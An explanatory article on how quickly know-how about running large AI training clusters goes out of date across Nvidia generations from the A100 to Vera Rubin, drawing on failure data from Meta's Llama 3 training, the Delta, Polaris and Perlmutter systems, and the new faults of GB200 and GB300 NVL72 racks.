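# New AI accelerator generations and how quickly knowledge of running large training jobs goes out of date

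## What does a new accelerator generation change for a team that trains large models?

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Training is a long series of numerical steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters slightly, and a single large run keeps a whole cluster busy for weeks or months. The engineers who keep it going learn which parts fail, what a failure looks like in the logs and which settings are fast, but much of this knowledge is specific to one particular machine.

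Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year. A generation is one accelerator design together with the interconnect, cooling and software sold with it. How quickly knowledge of older generations loses its value therefore matters in practice to anyone who trains large models. It also affects who will do the work. AI agents, which are AI models that work through tasks by themselves with tools such as a terminal, documentation and logs, now do a good deal of engineering. On a machine without a track record, the advantage might lie with them or with people who have kept earlier machines running through their first year.

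### The parts of a training cluster

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a family of language models with up to 405 billion parameters, describes one cluster in unusual detail. The hardware is no longer new, but the names of its parts are still in use.

The largest model was trained on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Each GPU draws up to 700 watts and has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked in layers beside the processor so that data travels only a short distance. Each server has eight GPUs and two ordinary processors. The GPUs in a server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own link, through switch chips called NVSwitch. The group of accelerators joined by the fastest links is called the scale-up domain. On an H100 cluster, it is usually the eight GPUs in a server.

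Traffic between servers goes over the slower scale-out network. Meta used a form of Ethernet for the 405-billion-parameter model and InfiniBand, a rival technology from supercomputing, for the smaller ones. Both gave each GPU 400 gigabits per second, roughly a ninth of what NVLink on the H100 carries in each direction. Capacity also falls with distance within the scale-out network. Two servers shared a rack, 192 racks made a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods made the full cluster of about 24,000. The links between pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed for every GPU to send at full speed at once.

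Several kinds of software sit on top of the hardware. Firmware is the code stored on the devices. The driver is the program the operating system uses to control a GPU. When Nvidia's driver detects a GPU error, it logs an XID code, a number that classifies the error. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as attention, on an accelerator. A collective library moves and combines data across many accelerators. Nvidia's is NCCL, and Meta ran a modified version called NCCLX. All of these produce telemetry, the logs, counters and sensor readings that engineers consult when something goes wrong.

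The job also needs storage for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's state from which training can resume. Meta's checkpoints took up between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes per GPU, and were saved to a system of 7,500 servers that could write 2 terabytes per second steadily and 7 at peak. Even at 4 gigabytes for every GPU, a checkpoint would have totaled about 66 terabytes and taken roughly half a minute to write at the steady rate.

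### Why one fault stops the whole job

A model of this size does not fit in one GPU's memory, so Meta's engineers split it across many. In the main stage of training, the eight GPUs of a server each held a slice of every weight matrix (tensor parallelism). Sixteen such groups each held a share of the model's 126 layers and passed results from one to the next (pipeline parallelism). Together, those 128 GPUs held one copy of the model. The full job ran 128 copies in parallel on different text (data parallelism), which used all 16,384 GPUs (8 × 16 × 128).

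At each step, every copy of the model calculates how its parameters should change. The collective library adds up these changes across all the copies, and no copy can update its parameters and continue until the sum is complete. Engineers call this a synchronous job. If one GPU fails, the sum never completes and the other 16,383 GPUs sit idle. The 127 intact copies can't easily carry on, because Meta also spread the optimiser's records (running averages that determine the size of each update) across the copies to save memory, and the failed GPU's share of those records is lost. The usual remedy is to stop the job, replace the bad server, load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps since then.

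A GPU that slows down without failing can also delay the whole training job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes single "stragglers" that slowed thousands of other GPUs but showed up in the telemetry only as slow communication.

Faults also differ in the size of their failure domain, which is the set of machines that one fault can take out of service together. In an H100 cluster, a bad GPU normally takes its whole eight-GPU server out of service, whereas a failed network switch can take out everything attached to it.

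### The arithmetic of failure

Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions over 54 days. They had planned 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades. Of the 419 unexpected interruptions, 148 came from faulty GPUs, 72 from HBM, 54 from software bugs, 35 from network switches and cables, 32 from unplanned maintenance on individual servers, and the rest from rarer causes. These counts are safer to use than the percentages in Meta's paper. The paper attributes 30.1% of the unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The same error affects its figure for all GPU-related causes, which is given as 58.7% but is 64% by the counts (268 of 419).

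Mean time between errors (MTBE) is operating hours divided by the number of errors. Over 54 days (1,296 hours), the job was unexpectedly interrupted about once every 3.1 hours. Across 16,384 GPUs, that is about 50,700 GPU-hours per interruption, or nearly six years of running for a single GPU with its share of server and network. Each GPU was therefore fairly dependable, but the job used so many that interruptions were still frequent.

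If GPUs fail independently and at a constant rate, a job's MTBE equals the MTBE per GPU divided by the number of GPUs. At Meta's rate, a job on 1,024 GPUs would run for about two days between interruptions, and one on 100,000 GPUs for half an hour. Both assumptions are less accurate for new machines, because one fault in a tightly coupled rack can affect many GPUs at once and weak parts tend to fail early.

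The time lost to an interruption depends on how quickly the team recovers. Goodput is the share of a run's elapsed time spent on training steps that are kept. Meta reported more than 90% "effective training time", a nearly identical measure. If that figure holds for the 54 days, the 466 interruptions took up less than 130 hours in total, or under 17 minutes each on average, including the time to notice the fault, restart and redo lost steps.

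A simple model shows where those minutes go. Let M be the time between interruptions, C the pause needed to write a checkpoint, T the interval between checkpoints and R the time to detect a fault and restart. An interruption falls on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the share of time lost is roughly

C/T + (T/2 + R)/M

Frequent checkpoints raise the first term and rare ones raise the second. The loss is smallest when T is the square root of 2CM. With Meta's 3.1 hours between interruptions, and illustrative values of 30 seconds for a pause and five minutes for a restart, the best interval is about 14 minutes and the loss is about 10%. If the same team moved to an unfamiliar machine that failed once an hour, the loss would be about 21%, even with the checkpoint interval adjusted to suit. Restarts would probably also take longer than five minutes, because fast restarts depend on software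 that already recognises the common faults. Meta's engineers had to intervene substantially by hand only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled the rest.

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures how well the chips work while the job is running, which goodput leaves out. It is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into the model's own calculations. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.) An H100 can perform up to about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Meta got 400 trillion per GPU on 16,384 GPUs, an MFU of 41%. Its MFU ranged from 38% to 43% across the stages of training. The rest of the capacity was lost to communication, waiting for data and uneven division of the work. With goodput at 90%, a little over a third of the chips' peak arithmetic went into the finished model, which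 was a good result by the standards of the time.

### Four layers of know-how

The knowledge behind such figures has four layers, and a new generation does not affect them all in the same way. It helps to consider them separately, though the same few people often have the knowledge in all four.

The hardware layer is knowledge of how the machine physically behaves. Meta's engineers found that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day because hotter air around noon lowered the GPUs' clock speeds. They also found that when tens of thousands of GPUs paused together, such as for a checkpoint, the data centre's power draw could change instantly by tens of megawatts. A team has to measure these effects by running the machine under load, because they aren't on a specification sheet and they vary with the chip, the cooling and the building.

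Some methods for diagnosing faults may carry over to a new accelerator generation, but knowledge of the symptoms is specific to the hardware that produces them. On the Llama 3 cluster, a broken NVLink connection often stalled a kernel that was reading another GPU's memory, without producing an error code. To find the fault, the engineers recorded every collective operation and its duration, then looked for the one that had not finished. That method might well work on any synchronous cluster. To find stragglers, they built a tool that ranked suspicious communications, and checking the top few was usually enough.

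Teams turn some of their knowledge into systems software, such as schedulers, checkpoint systems, automatic restarts and collective libraries. Meta's NCCLX, for example, split the traffic between each pair of GPUs into 16 streams because one large stream tended to overload a single network path while others stood empty. Such code keeps running after its author has moved on, but its assumptions about the machine can become false without anyone noticing. For example, a scheduler may treat eight GPUs as the natural unit.

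Performance tuning raises MFU through faster kernels, a better division of the model, and less waiting. Meta's engineers kept tensor parallelism inside the server because it needs the most bandwidth and the shortest delays, and ran data parallelism over the long network routes, which it can tolerate. They also removed one layer each from the first and last pipeline stages, which had extra work to do. Putting the heaviest traffic on the fastest links is a principle that applies beyond the H100, but the choice of eight-way tensor parallelism depends on that hardware, and a team with a larger scale-up domain has to reconsider that width.

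A team deals with all four layers at once during bring-up, the period of installing, testing and repairing a new cluster until it can run training jobs reliably.

### From the A100 to Vera Rubin

Some of Nvidia's last five designs for large-scale training differ from each other much more than others do. The table lists memory and power per GPU. GB200 and GB300 combine Nvidia's Grace processor with Blackwell GPUs, and Vera Rubin combines the newer Vera processor with Rubin GPUs. NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack in which 72 GPUs share one NVLink network.

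| System | Announced | First shipments | Memory | Power | NVLink generation | Scale-up domain | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 2020 | 40 or 80 GB HBM2/HBM2e | 400 W | 3 | usually 8 GPUs | mostly air |
| H100 | March 2022 | late 2022 | 80 GB HBM3 | 700 W | 4 | usually 8 GPUs | mostly air |
| GB200 NVL72 | March 2024 | late 2024 | 186 GB HBM3e | up to 1,200 W | 5 | 72 GPUs | liquid, with some fans |
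| GB300 NVL72 | March 2025 | mid-2025 | 288 GB HBM3e | up to 1,400 W | 5 | 72 GPUs | liquid, with some fans |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | January 2026 | August–October 2026 | 288 GB HBM4 | 1,800 W or more (analysts' figures) | 6 | 72 GPUs | liquid, no fans in the trays |

The move from the A100 to the H100 changed the chip a great deal but the server little, and a team still had eight GPUs in an air-cooled box. The move to the GB200 changed the whole system much more. The scale-up domain grew from 8 GPUs to 72, and its memory grew from 640 gigabytes to more than 13 terabytes. The GPUs in one rack draw over 80 kilowatts in total, so liquid cooling had to replace air, and the rack introduced new kinds of faults. The GB300 kept the same rack and NVLink generation, so a team that had mastered the GB200 had comparatively little to relearn.

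Vera Rubin falls somewhere in between, keeping the domain at 72 GPUs but with new memory, links and mechanical design. 郑 (2026), in *英伟达披露Vera Rubin最新进展，芯片已交付OpenAI等企业*, relayed Nvidia's account of a chassis without internal cables, fans or hoses, in which a compute tray takes a minute to assemble instead of hours. The cooling liquid can enter at 45 °C, warm enough for a data centre to do without chillers. Fewer cables and hoses should mean fewer loose connections and leaks, but the claim is the manufacturer's and few of these racks have been running for long. ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), on an August delivery to Microsoft, reported that a rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes, is fragile enough to need special transport, and needs a floor prepared for the load.

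Google's TPUs have followed a steadier course, with less change in the overall design of the machine from one generation to the next.

### What operators are installing at the end of 2026

Nvidia's Vera Rubin system is now reaching cloud providers. In July, *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the first racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. CoreWeave was offering the system in its cloud by 1 October, according to *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026). In mid-November, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) listed Nebius as a fifth provider. Nscale, a smaller British operator, has switched on its first Vera Rubin servers and expects to install more in the coming months, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers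 with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*.

Most of the equipment going into data centres this year is nevertheless older. Nvidia did not say how many racks it shipped, but Vera Rubin's share can be estimated in two ways. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that the new system brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That is less than a fifth of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in. The bank Nomura expects 1.63 million Rubin-family units in 2026 and 60,000 NVL72 racks of all kinds, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*. If a unit is one GPU, the Rubin chips would fill at most about 22,600 racks, leaving about 37,000 that must be Grace Blackwell machines.

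Nomura's forecasts also suggest a modest delay. In late November the bank cut its estimate of 2026 Rubin units by 19%, from 2.02 million, and moved some deliveries from the end of 2026 to early 2027. It blamed poor yields of HBM4 (the new memory type), a shortage of advanced packaging capacity at the chipmaker TSMC, and the heavier cooling that denser systems require. It raised its 2027 forecast for NVL72 racks from 66,000 to 75,000, so the delay looks like a matter of months.

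Nvidia presents the Vera Rubin launch as its smoothest yet. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) recounts the company's claim on its November call that the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) had brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell needed. That would fit with operators already knowing the rack's basic layout. But the figure comes from the seller, and reaching production is easier than keeping a training job running across thousands of GPUs for two months.

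The successor's schedule is less certain. Nvidia planned to release a new rack, Kyber, in 2027. It would connect 144 Rubin Ultra accelerators through seventh-generation NVLink, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026). In July the analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped to 2028. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the delay to the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the rack's trays, and adds that Nvidia dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. Nvidia denied the delay within days and said its roadmap was unchanged (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). On 17 November Nvidia again said the roadmap was on track.

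Both accounts could be true, since Rubin Ultra chips might ship in 2027 in the existing type of rack. The rack matters more to a training team than the name of the chip. If SemiAnalysis is right, the scale-up domain will stay at 72 GPUs for about another year, and software written for that size will stay useful equally long.

### Release cadence, run length and service life

Nvidia's releases have come closer together. More than two years passed between the first shipments of the A100 and the H100, and about two more before the GB200. The GB300 followed within a year, and Vera Rubin a little over a year after that. Kerravala describes the cadence as yearly, with Rubin Ultra due in 2027 and the next architecture, Feynman, in 2028. Many operators have less electricity than they could use, which gives them a reason to buy chips that produce more per megawatt. In a CoreWeave test that 郑 reports,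 Vera Rubin produced ten times as much output per megawatt as Grace Blackwell when running an existing model. The test did not measure training, where the gain may well be different.

A single training run is short compared with the year between accelerator generations. The computing budget for the largest Llama 3 model was 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At 400 trillion operations per second on each of 16,384 GPUs, that takes 67 days without a break, or about 75 days at 90% goodput. A team could fit at most four or five such runs into the year before the next generation appears, and would manage fewer in practice because bring-up and smaller experiments also need the machines. It could apply what it learns from the first run on a new machine to perhaps two or three more large runs before that machine stops being the newest.

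Older hardware will stay in use, however. Large cloud companies commonly spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts, and customers sign multi-year contracts. EconoTimes reports a June 2026 deal, worth about $30 billion, under which SpaceX supplies Google with computing capacity from roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs until June 2029. Someone will need to know how to repair those GPUs until the contract ends. If they were already on the market when the companies signed, and Nvidia keeps to its roadmap, three newer designs will have shipped by then.

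## Did lessons learned on the A100 hold on the H100?

H100 servers are much like A100 servers, so if knowledge of faults carries over between any two generations, it should carry over between these. The University of Illinois ran both chips on a system called Delta, whose logs allow a direct comparison. The parts that caused the most trouble on the A100 caused almost none on the H100. This result is solid, though its cause is partly unclear. Uncorrectable memory errors were about three times as frequent per GPU on the H100, but that figure is based on a few dozen events.

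### Two generations at one site

Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, followed 448 A100s for 895 days, from October 2022 to March 2025, and 608 H100s for the last 146 of those days. The A100s account for 9.6 million of the total 11.7 million GPU-hours. They had 40 gigabytes of memory each and were installed four or eight to a server, while the H100s had 96 gigabytes each and were installed four to a server. Each H100 was part of a GH200, a module that joins the GPU to Nvidia's Grace processor.

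The A100s and H100s ran under similar conditions. The A100s were busy 51% of the time and the H100s 41%. Liquid cooling kept the A100s at an average of 40 °C and the H100s at 37 °C, and researchers from much the same fields used both. Of the 1.4 million jobs they ran, 74% used a single GPU and only 2% used five or more, so Delta is better evidence about individual GPUs and servers than about a synchronous job on thousands of GPUs.

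The errors come from the XID codes in Delta's system logs. Cui and colleagues left out two codes that users' own programs usually cause. One fault often produces a burst of identical messages, so they merged messages from the same GPU that came within five seconds of each other. They matched the errors with the job scheduler's records and attributed a job's failure to the GPU if an error occurred in the 20 seconds before it.

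### The weak point moved

The table shows the main error counts, with rates worked out from the GPU-hours.

| Error | A100 count | H100 count | A100, per million GPU-hours | H100, per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory management unit (MMU) | 8,863 | 1,737 | 921 | 815 |
| GPU system processor (GSP) | 3,857 | 3 | 401 | 1.4 |
| NVLink | 1,922 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Link to the power management unit | 77 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
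| GPU fallen off the bus (driver cannot reach it) | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 34 | 24 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| Failed row remapping | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3.8 |

The GSP is a small control processor on the GPU that takes over some of the driver's work from the server's main processor. On the A100s it sometimes stopped responding to the driver, which left the GPU unusable until someone rebooted the server. In October 2022, for example, a GSP error ended a job. The staff stopped new jobs from starting on that server, waited for the running ones to finish, and rebooted it 23 hours after they had stopped new jobs. Such errors were hard to anticipate because 99% of them occurred with no other error beforehand.

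The effect of NVLink errors was less clear. NVLink checks each packet of data and resends any that arrive damaged, and Delta's engineers considered most of the logged errors harmless. But 42% of the errors affected more than one GPU, and 43 of the 80 jobs that encountered one failed.

The trouble with the H100s was their memory. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100s as on the A100s, with a mean time between errors of about 89,000 hours, compared with 283,000. The staff replaced four A100s in 895 days, all because they would not start, and two H100s in 146 days, both because of memory faults.

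Cui and colleagues conclude that hardware errors caused most of the job failures on the A100s and memory errors caused most of those on the H100s, but their job records show far more failures after MMU errors. On the A100s, 3,206 jobs failed just after an MMU error, compared with 43 after an NVLink error and 31 after a GSP error. On the H100s, 93 jobs failed after an MMU error and at most 15 after memory errors of all kinds. The MMU translates the addresses that a program uses into physical locations in memory, and either a bug in the program or a faulty chip can trigger an MMU error. These errors were the most common kind on both generations, at nearly the same rate. The main source of failures therefore changed only among the faults that clearly start in the machine. Operators have to repair these faults, but they account for a small share of the failed jobs.

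It is also odd that 3,857 GSP errors ended only 31 jobs. A GPU with a hung GSP probably keeps logging timeouts, and the five-second rule merges only those that come close together, so there were probably far fewer than 3,857 separate incidents. Some errors may also have occurred on idle GPUs.

H100 servers logged errors about half as often as A100 servers, once every 292 hours instead of every 154, but took an average of 2.2 hours to return to service instead of 0.88. These differences nearly cancelled out, and both kinds were available a little over 99% of the time. Cui and colleagues also simulated a month-long training job on all 608 H100s and found that it needed 31 spare GPUs, or 5%, to keep running 99.9% of the time. With recovery in five minutes instead of 2.2 hours, 2% was enough. A team that had learned to restore A100 servers quickly would have lost much of the benefit of the H100's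 lower error rate if it could not restore H100 servers as quickly.

### Why did the spare rows run out?

GPU memory stores extra check bits along with the data, which let the A100 and H100 correct a single flipped bit and detect two. Nvidia's driver treats a double-bit error, or repeated single-bit errors at one address, as uncorrectable. It tries to stop the program using that address, so that bad data does not spread, and marks the affected row of memory cells for replacement. At the next reset, the GPU substitutes a spare row, a process called row remapping that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation. A GPU of that generation can remap up to 512 rows, while its predecessors could only retire 64 pages of memory.

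The H100 has the same limit of 512 spare rows. On Delta, that is one spare row for every 80 megabytes of memory on the A100 and every 192 megabytes on the H100. Remapping succeeded for all 34 uncorrectable errors on the A100s but failed for 8 of the 24 on the H100s. Cui and colleagues infer that the recovery mechanism has not kept pace with the 2.4-fold increase in memory.

The overall limit can hardly be the direct cause, though, because the 608 H100s had only 24 uncorrectable errors in total during the study, and each GPU started with up to 512 spare rows. Remapping fails when one bank (a section of the memory) runs out of spare rows, according to the first version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025). More likely, a few H100s had a bad bank that had already used some of its spare rows before the count began. A larger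 reserve in each bank might still have helped.

That first version also covers Delta's early testing and 400 GPUs of a related model, the A40. It lists 35 failed remappings, all on just four GPUs and most during testing. The A100s' clean record in the later study therefore comes from a period when the staff had probably already removed the worst GPUs.

A reset reliably dealt with uncorrectable memory errors on Delta's A100s in normal operation, but the same routine failed a third of the time on the H100s. Engineers then had to monitor or replace the GPU.

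### How much of the difference is real?

With 34 events on one side and 24 on the other, chance has a large effect on the ratio. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√(1/34 + 1/24) ≈ 0.27

and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.9 to 5.4. Memory errors per GPU very likely did increase, but the increase could be twofold or fivefold.

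Per gigabyte, the H100's error rate was 1.33 times the A100's, with an interval from about 0.8 to 2.2, so the data are consistent with no difference. Cui and colleagues suggest two further reasons why the H100's HBM3 was more fragile. It has a lower signalling voltage, and it has more stacks, which makes it harder to remove heat. Both are plausible, but the larger memory alone can account for most of the result.

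The true uncertainty is wider than these intervals, because memory errors tend to come from a few weak parts. The two H100 memory errors that the study describes in detail happened on the same server, five days apart. If a few GPUs produced many of the 24 errors, the effective sample size is smaller than 24.

The H100 data also cover only the first months of service. Delta's system-wide mean time between errors (MTBE) was 0.15 hours during testing and rose to 1.4 hours in normal operation, after staff replaced bad parts and fixed software. The H100s had also been through testing, but their memory reliability may still improve as the remaining weak GPUs fail and are removed.

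H100 memory does not seem to have been as troublesome everywhere as it was on Delta. Meta's Llama 3 job, which ran on other H100s, had 72 interruptions from HBM, or one per 295,000 GPU-hours. That is close to the rate for Delta's A100s and less than a third of the rate for Delta's H100s. The comparison is rough, because Meta's GPUs had 80 gigabytes of memory instead of 96 and Meta counted interruptions, not logged errors. But a synchronous job can hardly survive an uncorrectable memory error, so the two measures shouldn't differ much.

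Chance can't plausibly explain why Delta's H100s logged no NVLink errors. At the A100's rate, they would have logged about 425. Even if each of the 80 affected A100 jobs counts as one incident, the expected number on the H100s is 18, and the probability of seeing none is about one in 50 million.

Something clearly changed, but perhaps not only the links. Cui and colleagues tested the H100s' links and found them working. They credit better hardware and drivers, but add that Nvidia may have changed how the driver logs NVLink errors. In a revised version of the earlier preprint, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) note that the driver logs XID codes inconsistently and that outsiders cannot check how, because its code is proprietary. NVLink stalled silently on Meta's Llama 3 cluster, so an engineer who took an empty log as proof of healthy links could have spent a long time looking for the fault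 elsewhere.

Packaging is another reason for caution. A GH200 combines the GPU and the main processor in one tightly integrated module, which Cui and colleagues think removed many connection faults. Ordinary H100 servers, like those Meta used for Llama 3, keep the processors and GPUs separate, so their owners could not count on the same improvement.

### The advice to switch off the GSP

According to Cui and colleagues, AWS responded to GSP failures by recommending that customers disable the GSP, giving up some performance for stability. This was reasonable on an A100, because the GSP exists only to speed up the driver's work and each failure required at least a reboot.

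At the A100's rate, Delta's H100s would have had about 850 GSP errors, but they had three. A team that copied the old setting to similar H100 machines would have lost performance to avoid a fault that had almost disappeared. A setting like this can easily stay in a start-up script for years after everyone has forgotten why it was added.

The improvement may not be due entirely to the new chip. Delta's engineers also noticed that the GSP became more stable with newer drivers, so the advice may have been going out of date on the A100 as well. Knowing how to repair the fault stayed useful for longer than the workaround did. The three errors on the H100s developed in the same way as those on the A100s, so an engineer who had dealt with a hung GSP before would have known to take the server out of service and reboot it.

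### The same chip at three sites

It helps to know how much identical chips differ between sites before attributing a difference to a new generation. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared memory errors on Delta, on Polaris at Argonne National Laboratory, and on Perlmutter at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*. "Ampere" is Nvidia's name for the A100's architecture.

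| System | GPUs | GPU-hours | Double-bit errors | Separate events | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 849 | 7.3 million | 9 | 2 | 3.7 million |
| Polaris | 2,240 | 14.7 million | 39,837 | 44 | 333,000 |
| Perlmutter | 7,604 | 45.8 million | 17,926 | 77 | 595,000 |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that error rates varied by more than three orders of magnitude, and by their figures Polaris had over 2,500 times as many double-bit errors per GPU per day as Delta. That ratio overstates the difference for someone running a training job, because one event can include thousands of errors but the first is enough to stop the program. If we count events instead, the rates for Polaris and Delta differ by a factor of about eleven, and those for Polaris and Perlmutter by a factor of less than two. Delta's rate is also very imprecise because it is based on two events. It includes 400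 A40s, which use another type of memory and which the data do not separate from the A100s.

Delta's H100s had 17 double-bit errors, or one per 125,000 GPU-hours. That is about 77 times the rate of Delta's A100s, which had one such error in 9.6 million GPU-hours, but only 2.7 times the rate of Polaris's A100s. Per gigabyte of memory, Delta's H100s and Polaris's A100s had about the same rate. The comparison between sites is rough because they collected their data differently, but it suggests that Delta's A100s had unusually few double-bit errors, and that a team coming from Polaris would have been much less surprised by the H100's memory errors.

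It is not clear why the sites differ. Zhu and colleagues found only weak correlations between errors and temperature, power or utilisation. Perlmutter's GPUs ran coolest, at 29 °C on average, yet Delta's had fewer errors at 36 °C. Most of the affected GPUs on Delta produced single-bit errors for only one to three weeks, so past errors were a poor guide to which GPU would have them next. The errors also came in bursts, with about 65% of Delta's recorded single-bit errors falling on one day in August 2023. A fixed checkpoint interval based on the average MTBE is therefore too long during a burst and too short the rest of the time. Zhu and colleagues recommend adjusting the interval as errors appear.

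They also compared the A100 with its predecessor, the V100, using data from the Summit supercomputer. Both chips use HBM2 memory, and their memory errors looked broadly similar, though the V100's bursts of errors were milder. Experience with memory faults may carry over better between chips that use the same type of memory.

### The same company, one large job later

A record from Meta shows how much the pattern of faults can change within one GPU generation. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) classify 678 unexpected interruptions of a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. They do not name the GPU, but it was almost certainly the H100, because their table lists HBM3 memory, which the H100 uses and Nvidia's A100 and Blackwell systems do not. A larger test in the same paper also ran on 98,000 H100s.

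The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3. With eight GPUs per server, this job was interrupted about once every 2.6 hours, or once per 83,000 GPU-hours. Its effective training time was between 95% and 97%.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3 memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices (attached to the server's internal bus) | 122 | 18.0% |
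| Timeouts in the collective library | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU (computation) | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| All other causes | 169 | 24.9% |

Faulty GPUs caused 35% of the interruptions to Llama 3's training, but only 7.4% in the later training. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the fall to work on specific failure modes and to aggressive removal of faulty GPUs. Memory became the leading cause mainly because other causes had shrunk. HBM caused about one interruption per 365,000 GPU-hours, slightly fewer than during the Llama 3 job, though the difference could be due to chance.

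Problems with PCIe devices, previously negligible, were now the second-largest group. Some came from a firmware bug that switched storage drives to read-only mode. Others came from GPUs that reported uncorrectable errors, and Meta may previously have counted some faults of that kind under "faulty GPU". Even allowing for this, an engineer who ranked the likely causes by their frequency in the Llama 3 job would have looked in the wrong place first, although the chip was probably the same.

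The 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from only seven servers. Meta's automation handled most other faults well, but people often had to investigate the numerical errors, and finding the cause took several hours to several days.

Interruption rates from one H100 cluster may not apply to a larger one either. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 eight-GPU servers per day, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes. Either the larger cluster was less reliable per GPU, or the two figures count different things.

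## What new faults came with rack-scale machines?

An H100 server is self-contained, so a team can test, reboot or replace it without affecting other servers. An NVL72 rack spreads the same functions over 27 trays that share switches, copper wiring, power and coolant. Many of the early faults in these racks came from the NVLink connections between trays and the firmware that controls them. Nvidia has since fixed many of these faults, but one bad part can still take all 72 GPUs in a rack out of service.

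### What can fail in each part

A GB200 or GB300 rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two Grace processors, and nine switch trays, each with two NVSwitch chips. Every GPU has 18 NVLink ports, one for each switch chip, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). That makes 1,296 links in the rack. Even GPUs in the same compute tray need the switch trays to exchange data over NVLink, so engineers can't fully test a compute tray outside a working rack.

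The compute tray is the closest equivalent to the old server. Ordinary H100 servers connect their processors and GPUs over PCIe, whereas the GB200 uses a faster direct link. This link sometimes failed to start during a GPU reset. Nvidia's release notes for GB200 firmware 1.3.2 (2026) report that the failure could crash the Grace processor's firmware and reboot the tray. SemiAnalysis' *Monitoring and health checks* explains that the tray's firmware must also match the versions on the switch trays and network cards. In an H100 server, most of the parts that have to match are in one box.

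Each switch tray is a small computer with its own operating system, disk and management controller. On some GB200 racks, log files filled the disk and set off health alarms. If one switch chip fails, each of the rack's 72 GPUs loses one link, or about 6% of its NVLink capacity. Rebooting some switch trays without the others may also cause NVLink errors afterwards. Nvidia's *Known Issues*, a list for GB200 owners, recommends restarting the NVLink control software once all the trays are back, or rebooting all nine together.

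The links between the trays run through a copper backplane at the rear of the rack, whereas the links between GPUs in an H100 server stay on a circuit board. Technicians can't see the backplane's connectors as they push a tray in, so they can misalign it slightly and cause a bad contact. The diagnostic software does not always identify the faulty part. When a link on a GB300 rack has the status "Unknown", the fault may be in the GPU, the switch tray or the cable cartridge (a section of the backplane), according to Lenovo's *GPU problems*.

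Operators have therefore worked out rules of thumb, which SemiAnalysis collected:

| Links that fail | Likely location of the fault |
|---|---|
| A single link | One connector pin, or one connection in the backplane |
| All links of one GPU | That GPU's link circuits, or its wiring to the connector |
| All links of one compute tray | The tray's circuit board, or its slot |
| Random links across the rack | The backplane |

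Engineers can also swap two trays to see whether the fault moves with the tray or stays with the slot. The technique is old, but they had to learn these patterns on the new racks.

An H100 server has its own power supplies, but the trays in an NVL72 rack share theirs. Power shelves feed direct current to the trays through a metal rail called a busbar, so a power fault can affect many trays at once. The shelves also run their own firmware. On Nvidia's own version of the rack, the management controller sometimes fails to turn a tray back on after power is restored.

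### How Meta's Catalina racks respond to leaks

Liquid cooling adds the risk of a leak beside live electronics. Meta's version of the GB200 system, Catalina, splits the 72 GPUs between two racks and joins them with extra NVLink cables. In data centres built for air cooling, neighbouring racks circulate the liquid and release its heat into the air. A controller in each GPU rack regulates the flow and responds to leaks (Arnold and Bowman, 2025, *Meta’s Catalina Platform (NVL72)*).

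| Leak | Location of sensors | Automatic response | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Cold plates (metal blocks that cool the chips) and hose joints | Report the leak | Swap the tray without an interruption |
| Tray | Circuit boards and bottom of the tray | Switch to standby and turn off liquid cooling | Interrupt the work and swap the tray |
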